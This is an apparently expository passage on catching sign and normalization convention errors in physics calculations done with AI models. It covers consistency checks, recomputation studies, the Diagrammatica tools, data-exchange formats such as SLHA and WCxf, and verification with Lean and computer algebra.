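Energy density must be positive under either signature. *Quantum Radiation from Black Holes* therefore defines the energy-momentum tensor so that it stays the same when the metric changes sign. In the scalar field example, where the energy formula came from a text with the other signature, the mistake shows up as a negative energy for a static field.

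Gauge invariance means that certain changes to the fields don't affect measurable results, so replacing a photon's polarization (the direction of its electric field) with its momentum must make the total amplitude zero. If one term has the wrong sign relative to the others, the total usually isn't zero.

The formulas of Romão and Silva allow a related, quicker check. The Higgs part of the Lagrangian contains a term that mixes the Z boson with an unphysical field, and physicists add a gauge-fixing term partly to cancel it. If the two terms come from books with opposite sign conventions, the mixing doubles instead of cancelling.

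Conservation of probability links the total cross-section to the amplitude for light to continue straight ahead, $f(0)$:

$$\sigma=\frac{4\pi}{k}\,\mathrm{Im}\,f(0),$$

where $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. A derivation that worked out the right-hand side with its own rules would get 0.665 barns, which conflicts with the quoted 105. But this requires the next order of the calculation, because the lowest-order amplitude has no imaginary part. Conservation of probability also sets an upper limit on the cross-section, but for photons with less energy than the electron's rest energy that limit is above 28,000 barns. A result of 105 barns is well within it.

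Measurable results can't depend on the renormalization scale μ, except through terms that the calculation leaves out. For the decay of the Higgs boson into bottom quarks, the width including the first correction is proportional to

$$m_b^2(\mu)\left[1+\frac{\alpha_s(\mu)}{\pi}\left(\frac{17}{3}+2\ln\frac{\mu^2}{M_H^2}\right)\right].$$

With the logarithm included, doubling $\mu$ from 125 to 250 GeV changes the width by about 3.5%. If someone quotes the correction from a paper that sets $\mu=M_H$, the logarithm is missing, and the same change in $\mu$ alters the width by about 10%. The test would not detect a coupling defined in MS instead of MS-bar, because that affects the constant and not the logarithm.

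Schwartz had Claude run this kind of test, along with comparisons to simpler calculations, and each check revealed errors in the equations or the code. Claude needed Schwartz to specify the checks, but each then took about five minutes.

The first four tests can all miss the sign error in the photon dipole coefficient. The operator is gauge invariant by itself, and a theory with the opposite sign would still have positive energy and conserve probability. The known limit here is the Standard Model. Calculating its contribution with Peskin and Schroeder's rules gives a positive coefficient, which conflicts with the −0.30 quoted from the paper on quark decays.

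### Repeating the calculation in a second convention

A more thorough test is to redo the calculation in another convention and compare a measurable quantity. If every input has been converted correctly, the results agree. An unconverted input will usually be right in one version and wrong in the other. In the photon dipole example, the calculation gives a decay rate of 1.21 times the Standard Model's with a plus sign in the covariant derivative, and 0.81 times with a minus sign and an unconverted −0.30. The disagreement shows that there is an error, but not which version is right.

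The second convention has to differ in the choice that caused the error. In the Thomson calculation, changing the metric signature would give 105 barns both times, while changing the units of charge would give 105 barns in one version and 0.665 barns in the other.

A checker can often avoid doing the work twice by leaving the choice as a symbol, as Romão and Silva do with signs. For the units of charge, let $e^2=\kappa\alpha$, where κ is 4π in Heaviside–Lorentz units and 1 in Gaussian units. The correct cross-section,

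$$\frac{8\pi}{3}\left(\frac{e^2}{\kappa}\right)^2\frac1{m^2}=\frac{8\pi\alpha^2}{3m^2},$$

doesn't contain κ once it is written in terms of α. The unconverted formula leaves a factor of $\kappa^2$. A measurable result that depends on κ must contain a mistake.

The test fails if the second calculation repeats the first one's mistakes, as it did when Bijnens and his colleagues calculated the muon term twice. Converting the finished calculation by a mechanical rule is even less independent. For example, the macro that switches the signature of the spinor review would carry any missing factor of 2 into both versions. To test the inputs, the checker has to convert each one again from its source. Even this won't reveal a formula for the wrong physical system, because changing conventions doesn't change which system the formula describes.

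The choice of quantity to compare also matters. The rate of $b\to s\gamma$ doesn't depend on the overall sign of $C_7$, so comparing rates can't reveal an error in that sign. Other quantities differ even when both calculations are right. In the conventions that *Quantum Radiation from Black Holes* compares, changing the signature reverses the sign of the scalar curvature, which describes how spacetime bends.

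Correct calculations that use different renormalization schemes or scales agree only approximately. After the first correction, the width of the Higgs decay is proportional to $2.8^2\times1.20\approx9.4$ with the bottom quark's mass at the Higgs scale, and to $4.18^2\times0.72\approx12.6$ with the mass at its own scale. The second is a third larger, although neither calculation contains a convention error. At this level of precision, a 10% mistake could easily go unnoticed in the comparison.

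### Evidence that recomputing finds more than reading

Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce results from 111 published papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for calculating the properties of materials. The instructions didn't ask for criticism, but the model raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers. They arose at different stages of the work:

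| When the concern first appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| While reading the paper | 3 |
| After a calculation failed | 22 |
| After a successful calculation disagreed with the paper | 49 |
| After a second, independent calculation | 14 |

Of the 88 concerns, 85 (96.6%) appeared only after the model had run a calculation. These were general criticisms of methods and results, and Huang doesn't report how many involved conventions.

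The figure also depends on how one counts. When another model classified the concerns without seeing the original labels, it judged that 71.6% arose after a calculation. In 22 cases, it judged that the first model's reading notes already contained the substance of the concern and that the calculation only measured its size. Huang points out that the papers had already passed peer review, which removes many errors that a reader could find. Reading might therefore be more effective on unreviewed work, such as a model's new derivation. The model was also instructed to reproduce results, not to look for mistakes while reading, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes a careful reader would have found.

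One of the three concerns from reading came from a comparison with a known limit. A paper gave the energy that binds a gas molecule to a carbon nanotube as 142 rydbergs (a unit of energy), at least a thousand times more than is plausible. The model noticed this by comparing the figure with a typical value, without any calculation. An error of a factor of 2 would have been much harder to spot.

Huang's study contains one clear convention error, which arose while he and the model were repairing old software to test one paper in more detail. The software was written for a description of electrons that left out their spin (a property with two possible values), and it doubled its results to compensate. The new description already included both values, so the software counted them twice. The mistake affected both the electric current and the charge. For the device shapes in the paper, other errors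 partly cancelled it, and some results looked nearly right. Huang and the model had to try other shapes to separate the errors, so checking against one known limit may not be enough when several things could be wrong.

*Grounded autonomous research* (Huang, 2026), a companion study, describes a model that calculated the magnetization of a crystal and declared high confidence because the result had the right symmetry. In a later session, the model compared the result with a published value and found that it was 2.44 times too large and had the opposite sign. The symmetry checks could not catch either error because they only tested whether the right components were zero, which a wrong factor or sign doesn't change. After some adjustment, the model came within 10% of the published value, but this was partly luck, and the result was off by 70% when the model repeated the calculation on a finer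 grid.

Checkers still need to read as well as recompute. A reviewer who read the manuscript of the 111-paper study found that the model had misinterpreted one of its own calculations and that some citations were inaccurate. Finding out which convention a source uses also mainly requires reading. A checker can calculate that the Thomson cross-section is 158 times too large, but still has to read the source to confirm why.

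It may also help to list the quoted inputs before starting to calculate. In the more detailed test, the model found 14 concerns about the paper when it listed them before using any tools, but only 5 when it read about the tools at the same time as the paper. Most of those 5 were ones the tools could easily test. This was a single comparison on one paper.

The convention record should also be complete before the model starts calculating, because in 49 of the 50 sessions that Huang could assess, the model never reopened the paper after that point. But a written record didn't stop Claude from reverting to its default conventions in Schwartz's project, so someone still has to compare the finished derivation with the record.

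### What to check first

Recomputing is slow. Huang allowed two to four hours per paper, and repairing the old software took about a week. Filling in one line of a convention record should take much less time, but a long derivation may have dozens of quoted inputs. At ten minutes each, 50 inputs would take more than eight hours.

Checking can start with the inputs that affect the most later steps, such as the factorization formula in Schwartz's project. Inputs from a different field or an older paper are also worth checking early, as are formulas that a model recalled without a source. A formula from the same textbook as the rest of the derivation is less likely to clash with it.

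The order of checks next depends on how much a mismatch would change the answer. Normalizations raised to a high power and signs that affect interference come first, while inputs that cancel can wait. In the ratio of a $b\to s\gamma$ rate to the Standard Model's rate, the strength of the weak force and the mass of the bottom quark cancel, but the relative sign of the two parts of $C_7$ still affects the result.

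A checker can also put off checking an input if a later test would expose an error in it. The Thomson error would probably show up in a comparison at the end of the calculation, because it is large and the result has a precise reference value. The sign of $C_7$ needs checking at the start, because both possible answers look reasonable and pass most physical tests.

Suppose a model mishandles the conventions of an average of 1% of its 50 quoted inputs, and 80% of those errors are in the ten inputs from unfamiliar sources. A checker who never missed an error would find one about every 17 hours on average by checking all the inputs, or about every four hours by checking only those ten, though the shorter check would leave a fifth of the errors in place. Nobody has measured how convention errors are distributed among inputs, so a checker who takes this shortcut should still test the final result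 against a known limit.

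## Software and file formats that fix conventions in advance

Checking fifty quoted inputs by hand takes a working day, but software could settle many of the conventions before the derivation starts. A model can choose the process to calculate and leave the algebra to a program that always uses the same conventions. File formats can attach a definition to each number, and software can check some of these definitions against others. These tools still depend on correct input, as Hayakawa and Kinoshita discovered when they used a real tensor in a program written for an imaginary one.

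### Diagrammatica: a form instead of a derivation

Menzo and colleagues built Diagrammatica, a set of tools that lets a model request a particle physics calculation by filling in a short form. To find the rate of a decay:

1. The model names the particles, gives their spins and picks a vertex type, which is the kind of interaction between them.
2. The program turns the form into a script for FeynCalc, a package that does particle physics algebra in Mathematica.
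3. The script squares the amplitude, sums over spins, evaluates the trace and inserts the masses and momenta.
4. The program returns a formula, which the model can simplify or export as a Python function.

Diagrammatica's code generator fixes details such as the sign in the antifermion's spin sum, so the model doesn't have to choose them. The model picks from 20 vertex types, each with a fixed formula. For example, "vector-axial" always means $\gamma^\mu(g_V-g_A\gamma_5)$, so the model can't accidentally use the version with a plus sign.

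Diagrammatica's exact calculations cover decays into two particles and collisions that produce two particles, using diagrams without loops. Each request squares a single diagram, so the program can't yet calculate interference between diagrams. For instance, an electron and a positron can turn into two muons through either a photon or a Z boson, and the relative sign of those two diagrams affects the rate. Diagrammatica doesn't protect against getting that sign wrong, which is one of the most damaging convention errors.

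Menzo and colleagues estimate how far the form narrows the model's options. For a model that writes its own code, they put the upper limit at 45 to 75 bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely alternatives. The form has 3 to 5 fields with about ten allowed values each. Each field therefore adds at most $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, which lowers the limit to between 10 and 17 bits.

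These figures are estimates based on assumed numbers of choices, not measurements of a model's behaviour, and they don't give an error rate. If a model got each choice wrong 5% of the time, as the paper's 46% estimate assumes, it would fill in every field correctly 86% of the time with 3 fields and 77% of the time with 5. The count includes only the spins and the vertex type. To get a numerical answer, the model must also supply masses, couplings and a factor for the number of colours.

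### Two test runs

Menzo and colleagues tested Diagrammatica on two tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed each one from a single prompt. Menzo and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without the tools, so the results show what the system can do but not how many errors it prevents.

The first task was to derive the rate of every simple decay of one particle into two. The agent produced 19 formulas in 29 minutes of model time. It derived some of them in two forms, one with vector and axial couplings and one with left- and right-handed couplings, and Mathematica confirmed that the forms agreed in all six comparisons. The agent also compared four results with known Standard Model values:

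| Decay | Calculated | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson to bottom quarks | 1.91 MeV | 1.96 MeV |
| Z boson to electron and positron | 83.9 MeV | 83.9 MeV |
| W boson to electron and neutrino | 227.2 MeV | 228.9 MeV |
| Top quark to W boson and bottom quark | 1.479 GeV | 1.424 GeV |

Even so, the published list of formulas contains an error. Consider a particle of mass $M$ and spin 1 that decays into a fermion and an antifermion, each of mass $m$. If the left- and right-handed couplings are equal, the interaction is purely vector, so the two forms should give the same rate. The vector form is proportional to $1+2m^2/M^2$, which is the standard result, but the left–right form is proportional to $1+m^2/2M^2$. The left–right form has a term containing $6\,\mathrm{Re}(g_Lg_R^*)$ that should contain $12\,\mathrm{Re}(g_Lg_R^*)$. The same factor of 2 is missing from three related formulas.

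Since the two forms agreed in Mathematica, the agent most likely dropped the factor when it typed up the results. The comparisons with the Standard Model couldn't reveal the missing factor, because the two that used left–right formulas were for the W boson and the top quark, where $g_R=0$ makes the incorrect term vanish.

The agent also made an unusual choice for fermion decays, calculating the decay into an antifermion where a physicist would normally expect another fermion. Menzo and colleagues consider both choices legitimate, but the formulas differ. For a decay that also produces a spinless particle of mass $m_S$, the agent's formula multiplies $|g_S|^2$ by $(m_1-m_2)^2-m_S^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the fermion masses. The formula for the ordinary decay has $(m_1+m_2)^2-m_S^2$ instead. If the second fermion is half as heavy as the first and the spinless particle is very light, using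 the agent's formula for the ordinary decay gives a rate for this coupling that is one ninth of the correct value.

The program caught this choice only once, when the agent asked for a rough estimate of a top quark decaying into a W boson and a bottom antiquark. A built-in check reported that electric charge wasn't conserved, and the agent corrected the request. The check couldn't be applied to the general formulas because they describe unnamed fermions without specified charges.

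The second task was to find how many extra electron–positron pairs a muon decay could produce and still be observable. The program listed 18 diagrams for one pair, 1,122 for two and 149,400 for three. The agent estimated the rates roughly and compared two of the estimates with exact calculations by another program, MadGraph. The estimate was about half the exact value for one pair and four times too high for two. A misplaced factor of 2 could easily go unnoticed at that level of accuracy, so this task tests the listing of diagrams much more than the handling of conventions.

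### Fixed tools or reference notes

A model can also write the calculation itself and look up conventions as needed. Diagrammatica includes 25 short linked documents for this purpose, on subjects such as spin sums and trace identities. Menzo and colleagues think the timing of these lookups matters more than their content. A note of about 200 tokens loaded just before the model writes a spin sum settles the convention for that sum, whereas a manual loaded at the start leaves the model to find the right line later. Ran and colleagues' experiment fits this view, since DeepSeek did much better with only the right formula than with a handbook that contained it.

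| | Fixed tool | Reference note |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies the convention | The program | The model |
| Effect on errors | Removes errors in the steps it covers | Makes errors less likely |
| What the model can calculate | Only what the designer anticipated | Anything it can derive |

Menzo and colleagues recommend fixed tools for mechanical steps such as traces and spin sums, and notes for choosing what to study and which limits to take. A model could also derive a new result using notes and then confirm it with a tool, if the tool covers that process. Menzo and colleagues didn't measure the difference in error rates between the two approaches.

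### Files that say what a number means

Particle physicists had to solve a similar problem when they began passing results from one program to another. Supersymmetric theories give every known particle an undiscovered partner, and separate programs calculate the partners' masses, their decays and the collisions that would produce them. *SUSY Les Houches Accord* (Skands, Allanach and colleagues, 2003) defined one set of conventions for all these programs. *Les Houches "Physics at TeV Colliders 2003"* describes three text files that the accord also specifies. The first contains the model's inputs, the second adds the calculated masses and couplings, and the third adds the decays.

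The position of a number in the file determines its meaning. For example, the section for Standard Model inputs might contain these lines:

```
Block SMINPUTS
    5   4.18     # bottom quark
    6   172.5    # top quark
```

Programs ignore the text after the # sign. Under the accord, entry 5 is always the bottom quark's MS-bar mass at a scale equal to that mass, and entry 6 is always the top quark's pole mass. Someone who puts the bottom quark's pole mass of 4.78 GeV in entry 5 produces a valid file with the wrong value.

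Some entries look wrong unless the reader knows the accord. For example, a neutralino, one of the predicted partner particles, can have a negative mass in these files. The minus sign replaces a factor of $i$ that would otherwise appear in the neutralino mixing matrix. If a program drops the sign, some interference terms come out with the wrong sign.

The original conventions covered only the simpler supersymmetric theories. *Les Houches "Physics at TeV Colliders 2005"* reports on extending them to others, such as those in which the new particles treat matter and antimatter differently.

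The Wilson coefficient exchange format, or WCxf, allows more than one set of conventions. Wilson coefficients, such as the photon dipole coefficient $C_7$, are numbers that describe how heavy particles affect processes at lower energies. Each one multiplies an operator, and a complete list of operators is called a basis. Physicists use many bases because different problems are easier in different ones. *LHC EFT WG Note* (2022) explains that each basis needs a unique definition, especially for comparing programs. Aebischer, Brivio and colleagues (2017), in *WCxf*, therefore put the definitions in public files that don't change, and each data file names the one it uses:

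```
eft: SMEFT
basis: Warsaw
scale: 1000
values:
  uphi_22: 1.0e-7
```

The first line names the theory, here the Standard Model with all possible small additions from heavy particles. The scale is the renormalization scale in GeV. The last line gives the coefficient of an operator that changes how the Higgs boson interacts with the charm quark. Several conventions apply without appearing in the file. The coefficient is in the MS-bar scheme unless the file specifies otherwise, its units are powers of GeV, and any omitted coefficient is zero.

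A Python program can convert the file to another basis. It loads the file, checks the format, looks up the conversion between the two named bases and applies it to each group of related operators. The basis called "Warsaw mass", for example, uses up-type quarks (up, charm and top) that each have a definite mass. The coefficients of this kind of operator form a 3 × 3 matrix $C$, and the conversion rule is

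$$C'=VC ,$$

where $V$ is the quark-mixing matrix. The single coefficient in the file becomes three:

| Quarks that the operator connects | Calculation | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Up and charm | $V_{us}\times10^{-7}$ | $0.225\times10^{-7}$ |
| Charm and charm | $V_{cs}\times10^{-7}$ | $0.973\times10^{-7}$ |
| Top and charm | $V_{ts}\times10^{-7}$ | $-0.041\times10^{-7}$ |

Changing the basis name without converting the coefficient would leave the charm–charm term nearly right. But the file would omit the charm–up term implied by the original coefficient, which lets the Higgs boson turn a charm quark into an up quark.

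Conversions may need other inputs too. If one basis includes the factor $em_b/16\pi^2$ in its dipole operator and another doesn't, the program needs a value for the bottom quark's mass, as well as the definition and scale to use for it.

The format defined by Aebischer and colleagues has entries for the theory, basis, scale and operators, but none for the sign in the covariant derivative. Someone who defines a basis can state that sign in a free-text description, which programs don't interpret. A dipole coefficient calculated with the opposite sign can therefore pass the format check and be converted between bases without a warning.

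### Definitions in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step in a proof. Lean is the most widely used one in current work on AI, and *HepLean* (2024) introduced a particle physics library written in it. The project later became PhysLean and is now part of Physlib, which also covers other areas of physics. Once the library defines a quantity, later proofs can reuse the definition instead of copying a formula from another source.

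Reusing definitions can prevent some mixed-convention errors. If a library defines the covariant derivative with a plus sign and derives the field strength from it, the field strength has the matching sign. Lean would reject a proof of the formula with the opposite sign.

The protection disappears if someone enters both formulas as assumptions. Suppose a derivation assumes $p^2=m^2$ and $p^2=-m^2$ for a particle with positive mass. These assumptions contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion. To rule this out, the author can prove that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions, which is a formal version of the consistency test for conventions.

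Lean also can't check whether a definition describes the intended physics. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) illustrates this with a short proof that kinetic energy, defined as $\tfrac12mv^2$, is never negative. If someone left out the ½, the definition would be wrong, but the same proof would still work because $mv^2$ is never negative either.

A recommended way to test a definition is to prove properties that it should have, including special cases and limits. For example, the derivative of kinetic energy with respect to velocity should equal the momentum, $mv$. If the definition of kinetic energy omitted the ½, the derivative would be $2mv$ and the proof would fail. But the proof would succeed if the library's definition of momentum were also too large by a factor of 2.

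Language models are better at proofs than at definitions, according to Krippendorf and colleagues. A model can keep revising a proof until Lean accepts it, but Lean gives no comparable feedback on whether a definition is the right one. People can't easily check the definitions themselves when models write very long proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September 2026, runs to 13 million lines.

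Formalization has found at least one substantial error in physics. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, examined a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two Higgs fields. For the theory to be stable, its potential energy must have a lower limit. The energy can be written as

$$V=K_0J_2+K_0^2J_4 ,$$

where $K_0$ measures the overall size of the fields, and $J_2$ and $J_4$ depend on how the fields compare with each other. The paper claimed that the energy has a lower limit if, for every such combination, either $J_4$ is positive or $J_4=0$ and $J_2$ isn't negative.

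Tooby-Smith found a counterexample. For one family of field combinations labelled by an angle θ, it has $J_2=-\sin\theta$ and $J_4=(1-\cos\theta)^2$. These satisfy the paper's condition at every angle. If θ isn't zero, the lowest energy is

$$V_{\min}=-\frac{J_2^2}{4J_4}=-\tfrac14\cot^2\frac\theta2 .$$

This is about −33 at 10° and −3,300 at 1°, in the units of the example. The energy has a minimum at each angle, but the minimum falls without limit as θ approaches zero.

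The mistake was logical and had nothing to do with conventions. It affects only theories on the boundary between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith expects it to have little effect on later research. But he chose the paper because he thought it was probably correct and would be easy to formalize, so other papers may contain similar errors. He also labels each statement as an input or a derived result, so readers can see which statements to compare with the original source.

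### Comparing formulas with computer algebra

Checking a formula numerically takes much less work than proving it formally. The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions is an online reference for functions common in physics. Greiner-Petter and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, compared it with computer algebra systems. Their method translates each formula into a system's own notation and tests whether its two sides agree, for example by calculating both at chosen values.

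A test like this can expose a wrong sign immediately. The library once had a stray minus sign in front of the right-hand side of this formula for a Legendre function, until Greiner-Petter reported it:

$$\mathsf Q_\nu^{-1/2}(\cos\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi}{2\sin\theta}\right)^{1/2}\frac{\cos\left((\nu+\frac12)\theta\right)}{\nu+\frac12} .$$

At ν = 0 and θ = 60°, both sides are 2.33. With the extra minus sign, the right-hand side would be −2.33.

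A correct formula can still produce a disagreement, because the systems define some functions differently. The inverse cotangent of −1 is −45° in the library and in Mathematica but 135° in Maple. Someone has to decide whether a failed test comes from an error in the library, a bug in the software or a missing conversion rule.

The translation itself can introduce a mixed-convention error. A pendulum's period depends on the complete elliptic integral, $K$. The library and Maple take $k$ as input, while Mathematica takes $k^2$. For a pendulum that swings 60° to each side, $k=0.5$, and the period is 7% longer than for a very small swing. Entering 0.5 instead of 0.25 in Mathematica makes the calculated increase 18%. Testing the translation at $k=0$ wouldn't reveal the mistake, because $k$ and $k^2$ are equal there.

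### When the input is already wrong

Diagrammatica's own documentation contains an example of an input problem. Menzo and colleagues illustrate the form with a Higgs boson decaying into bottom quarks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Initial particle | Higgs boson, spin 0, mass 125.2 GeV |
| Final particles | Bottom quark and antiquark, spin ½, mass 2.79 GeV each |
| Vertex type | Yukawa |
| Coupling | 0.017 |
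| Colour factor | 3 |

In the paper's formula for this decay, the coupling is the bottom quark's mass divided by 246 GeV. A mass of 2.79 GeV gives 0.0113, but the form lists 0.017, which corresponds to 4.18 GeV, the quark's mass at a different scale. Some authors multiply the coupling by √2, which would give 0.016, but the program doesn't use that definition. The form therefore appears to combine two definitions of the mass, and the program accepts it because each entry is valid by itself.

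The width is proportional to the square of the coupling, so this form gives 4.3 MeV instead of 1.9 MeV. The agent also got 4.31 MeV when it roughly estimated the width of this decay during the first test. It noticed the problem only because the bar for that estimate ran off the top of a chart. It blamed the pole mass and corrected the input, but a pole mass of 4.78 GeV would have given about 5.6 MeV, so its explanation was probably wrong.

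A better form could have one entry for the mass, along with its scheme and scale, and the program could calculate the coupling from it so that the two could not disagree. The program could also compare the mass with the Particle Data Group's value and flag any large difference. Neither safeguard would help with the coupling of an undiscovered particle, which has no accepted value. If a model takes that coupling from a paper, someone still has to read the paper to find out which conventions it uses.
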